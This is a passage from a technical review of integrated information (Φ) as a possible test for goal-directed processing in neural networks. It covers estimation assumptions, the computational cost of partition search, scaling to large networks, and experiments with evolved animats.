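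The procedure starts by treating the activations as Gaussian, meaning that they follow a bell curve both individually and jointly. Pigozzi and Levin first replace each unit's activations with their ranks and map the ranks onto a bell curve. Even then, 28.53% of their units failed a test of normality. The units that passed may still not be jointly Gaussian, because they can depend on one another in ways that a joint Gaussian distribution doesn't allow.

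The Gaussian assumption is convenient because every information quantity then follows from correlations, and Tegmark gives a closed formula for whole-minus-sum Φ. However, a Gaussian estimate misses dependence without correlation. In both the exclusive-or and parity-preserving pairs, every correlation between a unit's present state and any unit's next state is zero. A Gaussian estimate would therefore give both pairs a score of zero, although they are the clearest examples of downward causation and decoupling. When a study of a trained network reports synergy from Gaussian estimates, that synergy can only be the kind that appears in linear relationships.

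Next comes a graph of which units depend on which. For every pair of units, the researchers correlate one unit's activation with the other's one step later, and convert the correlation r into mutual information:

I = −½ ln(1 − r²)

A correlation of 0.6 gives about 0.22 nats, or 0.32 bits. A nat is the unit for natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits. Pigozzi and Levin's paper prints this formula without the logarithm, which would make the information between almost any two units negative. *Perspective Latents* includes the logarithm, and also sets to zero any link that fails a strict test of statistical significance. This step assumes that the network's structure can be inferred from pairs of units observed one step apart, so it would find no links among three units that depend on one another only jointly.

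The researchers then use the graph to decide where to cut the network into two groups. There are about 9 quintillion ways to split 64 units, so they use a spectral method instead of trying them all. This method gives each unit a number, its entry in the graph's Fiedler vector, so that strongly linked units get similar numbers. Units with positive numbers form one group and units with negative numbers form the other. Suppose four units form a chain, with links of strength 1 at both ends and a link of 0.1 in the middle. Their numbers are roughly −1, −0.9, 0.9 and 1, so the cut falls across the weak link.

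That is a sensible place to cut the chain, but in a real network the split may not minimise Φ. The method cuts where pairwise links are weak, whereas the minimum information partition depends on how well the state of each whole group predicts that group's future. When the spectral method gives no usable split, the code for *Perspective Latents* divides the units by their position in the list, which is arbitrary.

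Averaging is probably the most drastic step. The researchers replace each group with the mean of its units' standardised activations, which reduces 64 signals to two. The Φ_R that a paper reports for the network is the Φ_R of these two averages. Averaging assumes that the units within a group rise and fall together, but the strength of a link depends on r², which is the same for a correlation of 0.9 and one of −0.9. Two units with exactly opposite activity can therefore end up in the same group, where they cancel out. Averaging also loses any joint activity within a group that doesn't change its mean.

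Finally, *Perspective Latents* applies ΦID to the two averages. It computes the components separately at each time step, adds up the nine, and takes the median over the episode. Values at single time steps can be negative, even for components that would be positive on average. Information measures are averages by definition, so the median can differ from the Φ_R in the formula above when a few moments carry most of the information. Estimating the correlations from a whole episode also assumes that the same relationships hold throughout. An agent that spends the first half searching and the second half carrying something home may well violate this assumption.

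ΦID covers a single time step, so it captures all the information passing from past to future only if the next state depends on the present state alone. Mediano and colleagues warn that this condition often fails when some variables are unobserved. Averaging 64 signals into two leaves much unobserved, so the condition may fail even if the full network and its environment would have met it.

Some researchers avoid the Gaussian assumption. *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* (2026), which studies a grid of cells governed by a neural network, sorts each signal into eight levels and uses the resulting frequencies. This can pick up relationships that correlations miss, but two signals at two time steps have 4,096 possible combinations of levels, and most of them will not occur in a short recording. *DIPHINE* (2026) estimates the sixteen components with a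 diffusion model, a neural network that learns the distribution of a dataset by learning to remove noise from it. Either approach could replace the Gaussian formulas, but neither can recover the information lost if researchers first average each half of the network.

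## How large a network can be analysed?

Exact causal Φ is practical only for networks of up to about a dozen on-off units, and often fewer. Researchers can compute statistical Φ for tens or even hundreds of signals if they use a simpler measure or search less thoroughly for the weakest cut. The networks whose goals people most want to check are far larger than either limit.

### Where the cost comes from

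Each added on-off unit doubles the number of states in the transition table and the number of subsets that might be the most integrated. Within each subset, it doubles the number of mechanisms (groups of units whose joint causes and effects the method has to examine), and it at least doubles the number of cuts.

A two-way cut assigns each unit to one of two sides, which gives 2^n arrangements for n units. Swapping the sides gives the same cut, and neither side can be empty, so there are 2^(n−1) − 1 different cuts.

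| Units | States | Two-way cuts | Divisions into two or more parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 511 | 115,974 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 524,287 | 5 × 10^13 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 6 × 10^29 | 5 × 10^115 |

A computer that tests a million cuts a second would take half a millisecond to test every two-way cut of a 10-unit network and half a second for a 20-unit network. For 100 units it would need about 2 × 10^16 years, more than a million times the age of the universe.

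IIT 4.0 has to search all the partitions counted in the last column, and the true number is larger because its cuts also have directions. The search has to include cuts into more than two parts because, as Marshall and colleagues explain, a cut into many parts can have the lowest ratio of actual to possible loss even though it severs more connections.

The transition table is less of an obstacle than it looks. Since units update independently, each row needs only one number per unit. The *PyPhi* software (Mayner, Marshall and colleagues, 2017) uses this, so for 20 units it stores about 21 million numbers instead of a trillion. In an artificial network, the weights determine the whole table, so a program can compute rows as it needs them.

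The real trouble is that the other costs multiply. Hanson and Walker (2023), in *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory*, count the steps for IIT 3.0:

1. There are about 2^n one-way cuts, and the method rebuilds the system's whole causal structure after each of them.
2. Rebuilding the structure means examining about 2^n mechanisms.
3. For each mechanism, the method tries every group of units that it might affect or depend on, and every way of splitting that group. This takes about 3^n comparisons.

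Analysing one system of n units requires 12^n comparisons. Repeating the procedure for every subset of the network raises the total to 13^n, so each extra unit multiplies the work by 13. A network of ten units requires about 140 billion comparisons.

Mayner and colleagues give a steeper worst case, n × 53^n. Hanson and Walker could not find out how that figure was derived, and suggest that it may include cuts into more than two parts or count smaller operations. The published timings are much closer to Hanson and Walker's rate. They were measured on 32 processor cores, using rings of noisy majority gates, which are units that tend to adopt the state of most of their inputs. Three units took about 1 second, five took 16 seconds and seven took 2.75 hours. The time grew about tenfold per unit on average, but the rate rose from about fourfold between three and five units to about 25-fold between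 five and seven. At the 25-fold rate, a ring of ten would take nearly five years.

Mayner and colleagues put the practical limit at 10 to 12 units, but they must mean networks whose wiring is easier to analyse than that of these rings. Missing connections make the analysis much faster, because the program can rule out many causes and effects without calculating them. Mayner and colleagues also prove that if some unit can't influence another, even indirectly, the Φ of the whole system is zero. A feedforward network of any size can therefore be given its exact Φ, zero, without the full calculation.

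IIT 4.0 divides the computation differently. The search for the most integrated subset uses only φ_s, which doesn't involve mechanisms, so researchers can wait to compute the full causal structure until they have found that subset. Calculating Φ then also requires relations, the overlaps between causes and effects. Ten units can have up to 1,023 distinctions, and about 9 × 10^307 collections of distinctions could in principle overlap, which is too many to check one at a time.

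### The largest exact results

Exact studies of ordinary networks stay near or below the limit that Mayner and colleagues gave. Hanson and Walker discuss an eight-unit model of the yeast cell cycle, one of their larger examples. When they tried to trace every tied result in the IIT 3.0 calculation, instead of letting the software pick one, they could not include that network and worked mostly with systems of two to four units. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) limited its exact analysis to four and five units in order to check every inference against the true value.

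According to Hanson and Walker, researchers also typically report Φ for a system they have chosen and skip the part of the calculation that searches for the subset with the highest score. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) does this explicitly, defining system integration as a property of the complete candidate system. This is reasonable for a test of goals, where the network of interest is usually known, but it does not identify a complex as the theory defines it.

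Exact results exist for much larger networks with special wiring. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, studies rings in which each unit turns on if an odd number of units among itself and its next two neighbours are on (an exclusive-or). The rings have at least eight units, and the number of units isn't a multiple of three, so every state has exactly one predecessor. Mayeux proves that the whole ring always has a higher φ_s than any smaller subset of it, and that Φ can become arbitrarily large as the ring grows. The proof checker Lean 4 verified both results.

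So exact results are possible for some large networks. The proof works because every unit follows the same simple rule and the ring looks the same from every position. Training gives each unit different weights, so a trained network lacks the symmetry the proof needs.

### Is the difficulty unavoidable?

The exponential running times above are for known algorithms, and don't rule out a faster one. Computer scientists usually argue that a problem has no fast algorithm by showing that it is NP-hard, meaning that a fast algorithm for it could also be used to solve thousands of other problems quickly, and nobody has found a fast algorithm for any of those.

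The claim that Φ is NP-hard to compute appears to be a conjecture, not a theorem. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers an early version of Φ, which takes the minimum over all ways of cutting the network in two. He conjectures that even approximating this version is NP-hard, including for networks in which each unit depends on only a few others, and leaves the question as a challenge to readers. IIT 3.0 and 4.0 define Φ differently, so a proof for the early version wouldn't automatically apply to them.

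Aaronson also expects computing the exact value to be #P-hard, the corresponding label for counting problems, but considers this uninteresting because it only reflects the difficulty of calculating entropy exactly. In IIT 4.0, cutting a unit's inputs replaces them with random values, so the method needs the probability that the unit still turns on. If the unit follows a complicated logical formula with 50 inputs, finding that probability means counting how many of about 10^15 input patterns satisfy the formula. A researcher could estimate it well enough from a few thousand random patterns, so the counting problem matters less in practice than the search over cuts.

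For at least one related measure, the mutual information between the two sides of a cut, an algorithm can provably find the exact best two-way cut in a time that grows only with the cube of the number of units.

### Faster searches for the weakest cut

The algorithm, developed by Maurice Queyranne, relies on submodularity, a form of diminishing returns. A function that assigns a value to every group of units is submodular if adding a unit to a small group raises the value by at least as much as adding it to a larger group that contains the small one. Mutual information across a cut has this property.

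Queyranne's algorithm orders the units so that the best cut separating the last two is the one that isolates the last unit. It records the value of that cut. Any better cut must keep the two units on the same side, so the algorithm merges them into one unit and repeats the process. After n − 1 rounds, the lowest recorded value is that of the best cut.

In *Fast and exact search for the partition with minimal information loss*, Hidaka and Oizumi (2017) tested Queyranne's algorithm on simulated Gaussian data. It found the same cut as an exhaustive search at every size up to 16 units, the largest for which they could run both. For 40 units, they estimated that the exhaustive search would take 123 days, compared with one second for Queyranne's algorithm. For 1,000 units, the algorithm took about 2.7 hours.

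Even when mutual information can be computed quickly and exactly, it may be a poor measure of integration because it counts any dependence between two groups. For example, two unconnected halves of a network can have high mutual information if they receive the same input.

Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi (2017), in *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory*, therefore tried the algorithm on two measures that aren't submodular. Stochastic interaction compares the uncertainty in each part's next state, given that part's current state, with the uncertainty in the whole system's next state, given its current state. It includes correlations between parts at the same moment. Geometric integrated information counts only influences from one moment to the next, which is closer to what Φ is meant to measure. For these measures, the algorithm may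 group two units that the best cut would separate, and it can't split them again later.

In practice it rarely failed. For each setting, Kitazono and colleagues generated 100 random networks of 14 units and checked all 8,191 cuts of each network. Toker and Sommer tested spectral partitioning, which splits a network where the correlations between its units are weak, on networks of similar size in *Information Integration In Large Brain Networks* (2017) and its later journal version.

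| Search | What it minimised | Units | Agreement with exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queyranne | Mutual information | Up to 16 | Same cut at every size |
| Queyranne | Stochastic interaction | 14 | 100% |
| Queyranne | Geometric integrated information | 14 | 100% on fully random networks, 97% on networks with two separate blocks |
| Spectral | Normalised integrated information | 14–16 | Best cut, or one close to it, in most cases |

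When Queyranne's algorithm failed to find the best cut, it still found the second- or third-best, so its estimate of the amount of integration was close. But the cut itself was quite wrong, because it separated one unit from the other 13, whereas the best cut divided the network into its two halves. These results are accurate enough to use as a score, but not to identify which parts of the network work together.

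Above about 20 units, nobody can check every possible cut. For 50 units, Queyranne's algorithm evaluated 41,699 cuts out of about 563 trillion. Kitazono and colleagues compared the algorithm with a random search that spends most of its time on cuts with low scores. The two methods chose the same cut in every simulated network, with 50 units for stochastic interaction and 20 for the geometric measure. They also agreed on all 15 one-minute recordings from 64 electrodes on a monkey's brain. Two such different methods are unlikely to make the same mistake every time, so their agreement is good evidence, though not proof, that the algorithm found the right cuts.

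Toker and Sommer, however, report that the algorithm usually separates one unit from the rest, even when it minimises a normalised measure, which is divided by a factor meant to prevent an automatic bias towards small parts. Both groups are probably right about their own cases. Kitazono and colleagues didn't normalise, and they warn that normalisation can destroy submodularity even for mutual information. IIT 4.0 also normalises, and it gives cuts a direction, whereas Queyranne's algorithm requires a function that gives the same value for either side of a cut. The algorithm's guarantee therefore doesn't extend to φ_s.

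For larger networks, Toker and Sommer simulated 50 to 300 coupled oscillators and disconnected one half from the other, so they knew the correct cut in advance. Spectral partitioning came close to finding it. This is a fairly easy test, since a complete break is the easiest kind of boundary to detect in a table of correlations.

Toker and Sommer's method, according to Kitazono and colleagues, proposes several candidate cuts, calculates integrated information for each, and keeps the cut with the lowest value. Studies of trained agents have used a simpler version. Pigozzi and Levin make one spectral split and measure integrated information across it. Toker and Sommer's accuracy figures therefore don't apply to this simpler version. Neither they nor Kitazono and colleagues tested their search on trained artificial networks.

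### Avoiding the search, or shrinking the network

Choosing the cut in advance takes less computation than searching for the minimum. Atomic Φ does this by separating every unit from every other. *Measuring Integrated Information* (2018) notes that for one measure this cut provably gives the largest value of any cut, so it is a quick upper bound. More generally, any fixed cut scores at least as high as the minimum over all cuts, so fixing the cut tends to exaggerate integration.

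The exaggeration can be severe. Suppose four units, numbered 1 to 4, form two separate swapping pairs, and the network is always cut between units 2 and 3. Whole-minus-sum Φ is 0 bits if the pairs are 1–2 and 3–4, but 4 bits if they are 1–3 and 2–4, even though the two networks differ only in how their units are numbered.

PyPhi has an approximation for IIT 3.0 called "cut one", which tries only the cuts that sever one unit's inputs or outputs. For seven units this means 14 cuts instead of 126, but the running time for the ring fell only from 2.75 hours to 0.63 hours, because the program still has to examine all the mechanisms. The result is an upper bound on integrated information, and it could be well above the true value for a network of two loosely connected clusters, where the weakest cut runs between the clusters. A second option ignores any new mechanisms that appear after a cut. Mayner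 and colleagues say it is often accurate, but it could be too high or too low.

Gaussian formulas reduce a different part of the computation, the work of evaluating a single cut, which can otherwise require a sum over every state of the network. They need only the correlations among the units at two successive moments, which for 64 units form a 128 by 128 table. This made the searches above practical. However, the formulas miss any dependence that doesn't show up as correlation, and they need long recordings. A network of 10,000 units has 20,000 variables across two moments, and a recording with fewer than 20,000 time steps can't determine all their correlations without further assumptions.

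*Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks* instead computes Φ_R for every pair of electrodes, uses these values as link strengths in a graph, and finds the cut that severs the least total strength. A hundred units have only 4,950 pairs, and fast exact methods exist for finding such a cut. The study also used only trials in which the experimenters stimulated the neurons, which brings it closer to the interventions that causal Φ requires. But the sum over pairs can differ from the Φ_R of the two groups, because it can miss dependence that involves three or more units and can count the same shared signal many times.

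The most drastic approach is to group units until the network is small enough to analyse, as in studies of trained agents that average 64 signals into two. The calculation is then trivial, but the result depends on what information the averages preserve.

### What happens to Φ as a network grows

Even with unlimited computing power, it would be hard to know what counts as a high score for a large network. Hanson and Walker derive an upper bound on Φ in IIT 3.0 of 2^(n−2) × n × (n + 1) for a network of n units, which is 6 for two units and 28,160 for ten. The bound is loose, as the highest Φ they calculated among all 256 possible deterministic networks of two on-off units was 1.5. For IIT 4.0, Mayeux notes that the known upper bounds grow faster than exponentially.

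Bounds limit what is possible but don't describe how large systems typically behave. *Scaling Behaviour and Critical Phase Transitions in Integrated Information Theory* (Aguilera, 2019) studies typical behaviour using a model from physics in which every unit influences every other with equal strength. Because the units are interchangeable, the effect of a two-way cut depends only on the number of units on each side. A network of 100 units then has 50 cuts to consider instead of 6 × 10^29.

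The model also has a critical point. When the influences are weak, the units fluctuate almost independently, and when they are strong enough, most units line up. Near the critical point, small disturbances can spread through the whole network, so one might expect integration to peak there. Aguilera argues that some of the mathematical choices in IIT 3.0 keep Φ from reflecting this transition properly, and proposes changing them.

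A simpler network shows how much depends on the version of Φ. Let each unit's next value be c times the average of all the present values, plus its own random noise, with c between 0 and 1. If the network has an even number of units and the cut divides it in half, the formulas from the previous section reduce to:

Information in the whole = −½ log₂(1 − c²)

Φ_WMS = ½ log₂(1 − c²) + log₂[(4 − c²) / (2 − c²)²]

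Φ_R = ½ log₂[(4 − c²) / (2 − c²)²]

| c | Information in the whole (bits) | Φ_WMS (bits) | Φ_R (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 2.83 | −1.29 | 0.77 |

None of these formulas depends on the number of units, so the row for c = 0.8 would be the same for two million units. That row matches the pair of signals with uncorrelated noise in the previous section. As c approaches 1, this network's critical point, the information in the whole grows without limit. Whole-minus-sum Φ falls without limit because of its double subtraction, while Φ_R levels off at 0.79 bits.

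In Mayeux's rings, by contrast, capital Φ grows with size. No general correction can therefore turn a network's score into a score per unit, and comparing a large network with a small one gives little evidence about which is more likely to have goals. It is much safer to compare a network with an untrained one of the same size and design.

### Networks of billions of units

Even the fast methods could not analyse a network of a billion units. If the running time of Hidaka and Oizumi's search kept growing at the rate they measured, 10,000 units would take about six months on their computer and a billion would take about 6 × 10^15 years. Listing the correlations between all pairs of a billion units would take 5 × 10^17 numbers. Developers usually give the size of a large network as its number of weights, which is far greater than its number of units, since two layers of 10,000 units each can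 have 100 million connections between them. But even two such layers have far more units than these searches have handled.

So even if some version of Φ were a valid sign of goals, researchers would have to compute it on a summary of the network, such as a few averages or a small sample of units. The summary's score can be far from the network's, and it can be either too high or too low. For example, a four-unit network might consist of a swapping pair and a matched pair, whose two units always agree and each copy themselves. If a cut puts one unit from each pair on either side, whole-minus-sum Φ for the network is 1 bit. A summary that keeps only the swapping pair scores 2 bits, and one that keeps only the matched pair scores −1.

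This weakens the main attraction of Φ as a diagnostic tool, which was that it might reveal goal-directed processing without anyone knowing what to look for. A plan may involve only a small part of a network's activity, and averaging over millions of units could easily erase it. To choose a summary that keeps the plan, researchers would need some idea of where it is in the network, and they could then study it directly.

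## Does integrated information rise as simulated agents evolve?

Integrated information usually rises when agents with very few units evolve to do a task that requires memory. It may stay at zero when the task is easier, and in two experiments it fell as the agents improved. Most of these agents have 8 to 16 units, so researchers can score the units themselves instead of averages over large groups.

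### Animats and Markov Brains

An animat is a simulated agent with sensors, motors and a small network between them. In most of these experiments the network is a Markov Brain, whose units are on or off and are linked by logic gates. Each gate reads a few units, looks up their combined state in a table, and sets one or more units for the next step. The table may give one fixed output for each input, or the probabilities of several outputs.

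A genome, which is a long list of numbers, specifies an animat's gates and the units they connect. A program builds an animat from each genome in a population and measures its fitness, which is a score for how well it does the task. The program then copies the genomes into the next generation with random changes, making more copies of those with higher fitness. Afterwards, researchers trace one survivor's ancestors back to the start and measure Φ along this line of descent.

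Markov Brains suit exact calculation because the gates supply the transition probability matrix directly and four on-off units have only 16 joint states. The wiring also evolves, so a loop in the final network is a result of the experiment rather than the design. Causal Φ assumes independence between units, which a gate would break if it turned two units on together half the time and off together the other half. *The Evolution of Neuroplasticity and the Effect on Integrated Information* (Sheneman, Schossau and Hintze, 2019) therefore uses gates whose outputs vary independently.

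### One bit of memory in a maze

In *Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats*, Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011) evolved animats to cross a maze of parallel walls, each with a single door. A beacon in each doorway showed whether the next door was to the right, but the signal disappeared once the animat stepped through. To use the signal, the animat had to remember one bit until it reached the next wall. Each animat had six sensors, four internal units and two motors. Edlund and colleagues ran evolution 64 times, with 300 animats per generation for 50,000 generations, and changed the maze every 100 generations so that no lineage could succeed by adapting to one layout.

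They used a statistical Φ, computed from activity recorded while the animats moved through test mazes. Across a given cut it is:

Φ = sum over parts of H(part now | part next) − H(whole now | whole next)

Each term is the uncertainty that remains about a present state once the next state is known. A network of twelve units can be divided in about 4.2 million ways, few enough to search them all for the weakest cut. Edlund and colleagues then looked for the subset of units with the highest Φ, called the main complex.

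They compared the final animats of the 64 runs using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the runs in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated:

| Measure | What it captures | Correlation with fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Φ of the main complex | Integration across the weakest cut of the highest-scoring subset | 0.94 |
| Atomic Φ | The same formula with every unit as its own part | 0.78 |
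| Multi-information | How far the units' states depend on one another at a single moment | 0.78 |
| Sensor–motor information | How well the present sensors predict the next motor state | 0.63 |
| Atomic whole-minus-sum | Prediction by the whole minus prediction by single units | 0.55 |
| Total information | How well the whole network's state predicts its next state | 0.34 |

A correlation of 0.94 is very high, but one evolutionary step, starting to use the beacon, could account for much of it. The runs fell into two groups, one above 70% of the best possible fitness and one below about 60%. Every animat in the upper group used the beacon, and only one in the lower group did. If the groups were equal in size, a measure that separated the two groups but ranked the animats within each at random would still have a correlation of 0.75 with fitness.

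The formula also counts agreement between unconnected units. Suppose two sensors read the same coin toss, with a new toss at every step. Each sensor's next state gives no information about its present state, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains for each, or 2 bits in total. The two sensors always agree, so the pair's present state has only 1 bit of uncertainty. The formula therefore gives the pair a Φ of 2 − 1 = 1 bit, though neither sensor affects the other. For comparison, Edlund and colleagues report that Φ for their main complexes was almost always below 2 bits.

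This matters because their main complexes usually consisted of sensors and motors, with the memory unit joining only occasionally. The maze sets the sensors' states, and an animat that moves in an orderly way sees orderly patterns of walls and doors. Part of the correlation may therefore arise because good navigation coordinates the sensor readings, in which case Φ partly measures behaviour. The table supports this explanation, since multi-information ignores time and still does as well as atomic Φ. A diagnostic test is supposed to measure something other than behaviour, so this is a serious weakness in the best-known result.

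### The least Φ at each level of fitness

Joshi, Tononi and Koch (2013), in *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*, repeated the maze experiment with 126 new runs of 60,000 generations each. The correlation between Φ and fitness across runs was 0.79, lower than the original 0.94. They also calculated the correlation within each run, following one lineage through time. The average was 0.69, with a reported variance of 0.24. Taken literally, that variance means that Φ tended to fall as fitness rose in some runs, because correlations that were all between 0 and 1 could not vary that much around an average of 0.69.

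In a plot of Φ against fitness for all the sampled animats, the points had a sharp lower edge that rose with fitness but no visible upper edge, so animats with the same fitness could have very different Φ. Joshi and colleagues also designed a near-optimal network by hand, nicknamed Einstein. Its Φ was 1.68 bits, just above the minimum for its fitness, so any Φ the evolved animats had beyond that level was unnecessary for the task.

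Joshi and colleagues concluded that the earlier correlation was a by-product of this lower edge. When most animats lie close to it, Φ and fitness rise together, and the correlation weakens as more animats move above it.

A minimum score supports inference in only one direction. If no animat above 80% fitness ever scored below 1 bit, a score of 0.5 bits would be good evidence that an animat is not a top performer, but a score of 2 bits would be compatible with any level of fitness. A test for goals needs high scores to be informative, but the data give only a lower bound.

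The minimum also reflects only the networks that evolution found. Roughly 7,500 sampled animats lay above it, but successive animats in a lineage are close relatives, so they count as far fewer independent attempts. A better network with less Φ might exist that mutation rarely reaches.

Joshi and colleagues showed that selection produced the high values. In 64 runs, they let animats evolve normally for 45,000 generations, reaching a best fitness of 91% and a highest Φ of 1.57 bits. They then chose parents at random. Within 1,000 generations, the best fitness had fallen to 0.03%, and the corresponding Φ was 0.12 bits. Accumulating mutations alone did not keep Φ high in these networks, so the maze was probably responsible.

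### Blocks that are harder to tell apart

If Φ rises because a task requires memory, it should rise further when the task requires more memory. Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, using the game from *A Tale of Two Animats* in which an animat catches or avoids falling blocks. The blocks drift sideways as they fall. The animat is three squares wide and has two sensors, one at each end with a gap between them, as well as four hidden units and two motors. Albantakis and colleagues ran 50 evolutionary histories of 60,000 generations for each of four tasks.

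The study averaged causal Φ from IIT 3.0 over the states that each animat visited during play. Sensors receive nothing from the rest of the network and motors send nothing back, so only the four hidden units could belong to a main complex. Excluding the sensors removes the problem with sensor readings in the maze experiments.

| Task | Catch sizes | Avoid sizes | Average final fitness | Average correlation of Φ with fitness | Runs (of 50) where integration rose significantly with fitness |
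|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 94% | 0.11 | 12 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 94% | 0.21 | 24 |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 83% | 0.27 | 24 |
| 4 | 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 80% | 0.50 | 33 |

In Task 1, only the larger block can cover both sensors at once, so a single reading can reveal its size, but the animat still needs two readings to tell which way a block is moving. In Task 4, it has to combine readings from at least three time steps to identify the size. The correlations are higher in tasks that demand more memory, but all four are far below the figure from the original maze experiment. Because they are averages within runs, they are better compared with the 0.69 that Joshi and colleagues found, which is also higher than all four.

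Albantakis and colleagues found that a simpler measure, the number of concepts in the network, predicted fitness better than Φ in every task. A concept is a group of units with irreducible causes and effects, and they counted every concept whether or not it belonged to an integrated whole. The count's average correlation with fitness was 0.38 in Task 1 and 0.71 in Task 4.

Integration was not necessary for perfect play in the easier tasks. Of the 13 runs that ended with perfect play in Task 1, seven produced networks with a Φ of zero. These networks stored information about the past in two units, each of which fed back only to itself, and IIT 3.0 assigns no Φ to a single unit because it can't be divided. IIT 4.0 can assign Φ to a single self-sustaining unit, so the same networks might not score zero under that version. In Task 2, six of the 22 perfect runs had a Φ of zero. In Task 4, where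 no final network was perfect, all eight runs above 90% had integrated networks, and the best network without integration reached 89.8%.

Harder tasks require more memory, but animats also score lower on them, so Albantakis and colleagues compared tasks at equal fitness. The seven fittest runs of Task 4 performed about as well as the average run of Task 1 but had significantly higher Φ. The nine fittest runs of Task 3 also had significantly higher Φ. Choosing the best runs of a hard task could exaggerate the difference, because Φ and fitness are correlated within the task. However, Φ was also higher in Task 4 across all 50 runs, which performed worse than those of Task 1, so performance alone can't explain the higher Φ.

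The clearest evidence came from changing the animats' bodies while keeping the task the same. Albantakis and colleagues evolved another 50 lineages on Task 1 with one sensor disabled, so that no single reading could reveal a block's size. These animats scored lower, at 83% on average, but had significantly higher Φ. Integration rose significantly with fitness in 36 of the 50 runs, compared with 12 when both sensors worked. An extra sensor can thus reduce the need for internal integration. Disabling one motor also raised Φ, because the animat then had to coordinate its movements over several steps.

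This result is awkward for using Φ as a test of goals, because Φ differed between agents with one sensor and agents with two, even though the game rewarded both for catching blocks of size 1 and avoiding blocks of size 3. Φ differed because agents with one sensor had to remember information that agents with two could sense directly.

Other animats in falling-block and group tasks fit the same account. In *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change*, Albantakis and Tononi (2015) started with perfectly adapted animats, some integrated and some with a Φ of zero, then made the task harder. When the new blocks were consistent with the old rules, the integrated animats lost less fitness at first, and their descendants recovered faster. All the animats started with equal performance, and coping with new conditions is closer to what goal-directed processing should allow.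 But the integrated animats also had many irreducible mechanisms, which could have helped regardless of integration, and the recovery happened through further evolution. The short published summary reports no such advantage when the old rules were reversed.

Interacting with other animats places the same kind of demand on an animat. *How cognitive and environmental constraints influence the reliability of simulated animats* (2020) reports significantly lower Φ in two set-ups where fitness did not depend on interactions with other animats.

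### Two experiments in which Φ fell

Pae and Krichmar (2025), in *Integrated Information in Genetically Evolved Braitenberg Vehicles*, evolved small robots to imitate the vehicles in a book by Valentino Braitenberg. These vehicles have two light sensors wired directly to two wheels. The vehicle turns away from a light if each sensor drives the wheel on its own side, and towards it if the wires cross. Two other types use inhibitory wiring, in which more light slows a wheel.

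The evolving robots had four hidden units between their sensors and motors, and each hidden unit was connected to itself and to the other three. Evolution changed only the connection strengths. Pae and Krichmar ran five histories of 1,000 generations for each of the four vehicle types and scored each robot by how closely its path matched the ideal vehicle's. They calculated Φ for the hidden units with the IIT 3.0 software and found that it fell over the generations in all four types.

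The need for memory explains this fall well. The ideal vehicle is a reflex with no hidden units, so a robot can imitate it by passing the sensor signals through and weakening the loops between hidden units. The starting point matters too. Albantakis and colleagues began with networks that had no connections, so Φ started at zero and could only rise. Pae and Krichmar began with fully connected hidden layers and random weights, so Φ had plenty of room to fall. A report that evolution raised or lowered Φ is hard to interpret without knowing what the first generation's networks looked like.

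A high Φ is also weak evidence of how well an individual robot performs. Among the robots that steered towards the light, an early one described by Pae and Krichmar had a Φ of 2.09 but followed a less accurate path than two late ones with values of 1.45 and 0.

Pae and Krichmar interpret the fall as a transition from random to "stereotyped, goal-driven behavior", and compare it with rats whose planned actions turn into habits. That comparison conflicts with the term "goal-driven", since a habit is a fixed response and not a choice based on expected outcomes. Their method is also less reliable than an exact calculation, because they converted each unit's continuous activity to on or off, estimated the transitions from recordings, and had to assume something about states the robots never visited. Their statistical tests used the 25 best robots from each population, but these robots are closely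 related, so five histories per type is a more realistic sample size.

The animats of Sheneman and colleagues had a task much closer to pursuing a goal. Each animat had to reach a target on a grid, and an arrow on every square showed the way. It had four actions, which turned it left, turned it right, moved it forward or did nothing, but which action did what changed between trials. There were 24 possible assignments, so the animat had to learn during its life what each action did. Special gates let it learn by making an output more likely after positive internal feedback and less likely after negative internal feedback.

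Sheneman and colleagues gave the animats 16 units and ran 200 simulations of 200,000 generations each. They analyzed only the 13 runs that produced animats that reached the target at least twice as often with learning switched on as with it off. Average atomic Φ fell over the generations. To track Φ within a lifetime, the researchers recalculated it every 50 steps from the current transition probabilities, giving all present states equal weight. This version avoids the problem of sensor readings that match only because the sensors detect the same thing. It also fell during the animats' lives.

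Sheneman and colleagues measured a drop in integrated information when animats learned. They acknowledge this in their conclusion, although their abstract says that learning increases the ability to integrate information. The drop within a lifetime became smaller in later generations, and they suggest that evolution had made learning more efficient. A simpler explanation is that later animats began life with less Φ, so they had less of it to lose.

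These animats are also the best reason to prefer a minimum over a correlation. Animats in early generations could have high atomic Φ while performing badly, so the average could fall as performance improved. Yet the lowest values still rose with performance, as in the maze. Sheneman and colleagues drew this lower edge by hand, so its exact shape means little, but a simple upward trend could not produce both a falling average and a rising minimum.

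### Selecting for Φ

If networks with more Φ are better at a task, rewarding Φ might help evolution to find good ones. Schossau, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems*, tried this with atomic Φ and seven other measures. They calculated fitness as:

fitness = 1.1^performance × (1 + Φ / highest possible Φ)

In their block-catching task, performance is the number of correct responses in 80 trials. Raising Φ from zero to its maximum doubles fitness, about as much as seven more correct responses would. They also used a task with no environment, in which the animat receives only a clock signal and has to produce a sequence of zeros and ones that is as hard to compress as possible. For each measure and task, they ran 128 histories of 10,000 generations.

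Rewarding Φ improved performance in both tasks. Schossau and colleagues explain that a mutation may improve a network's internal organisation before it affects behaviour. Ordinary selection does not favour such a mutation, so it may disappear by chance. A bonus for Φ keeps it in the population until a later mutation makes it useful.

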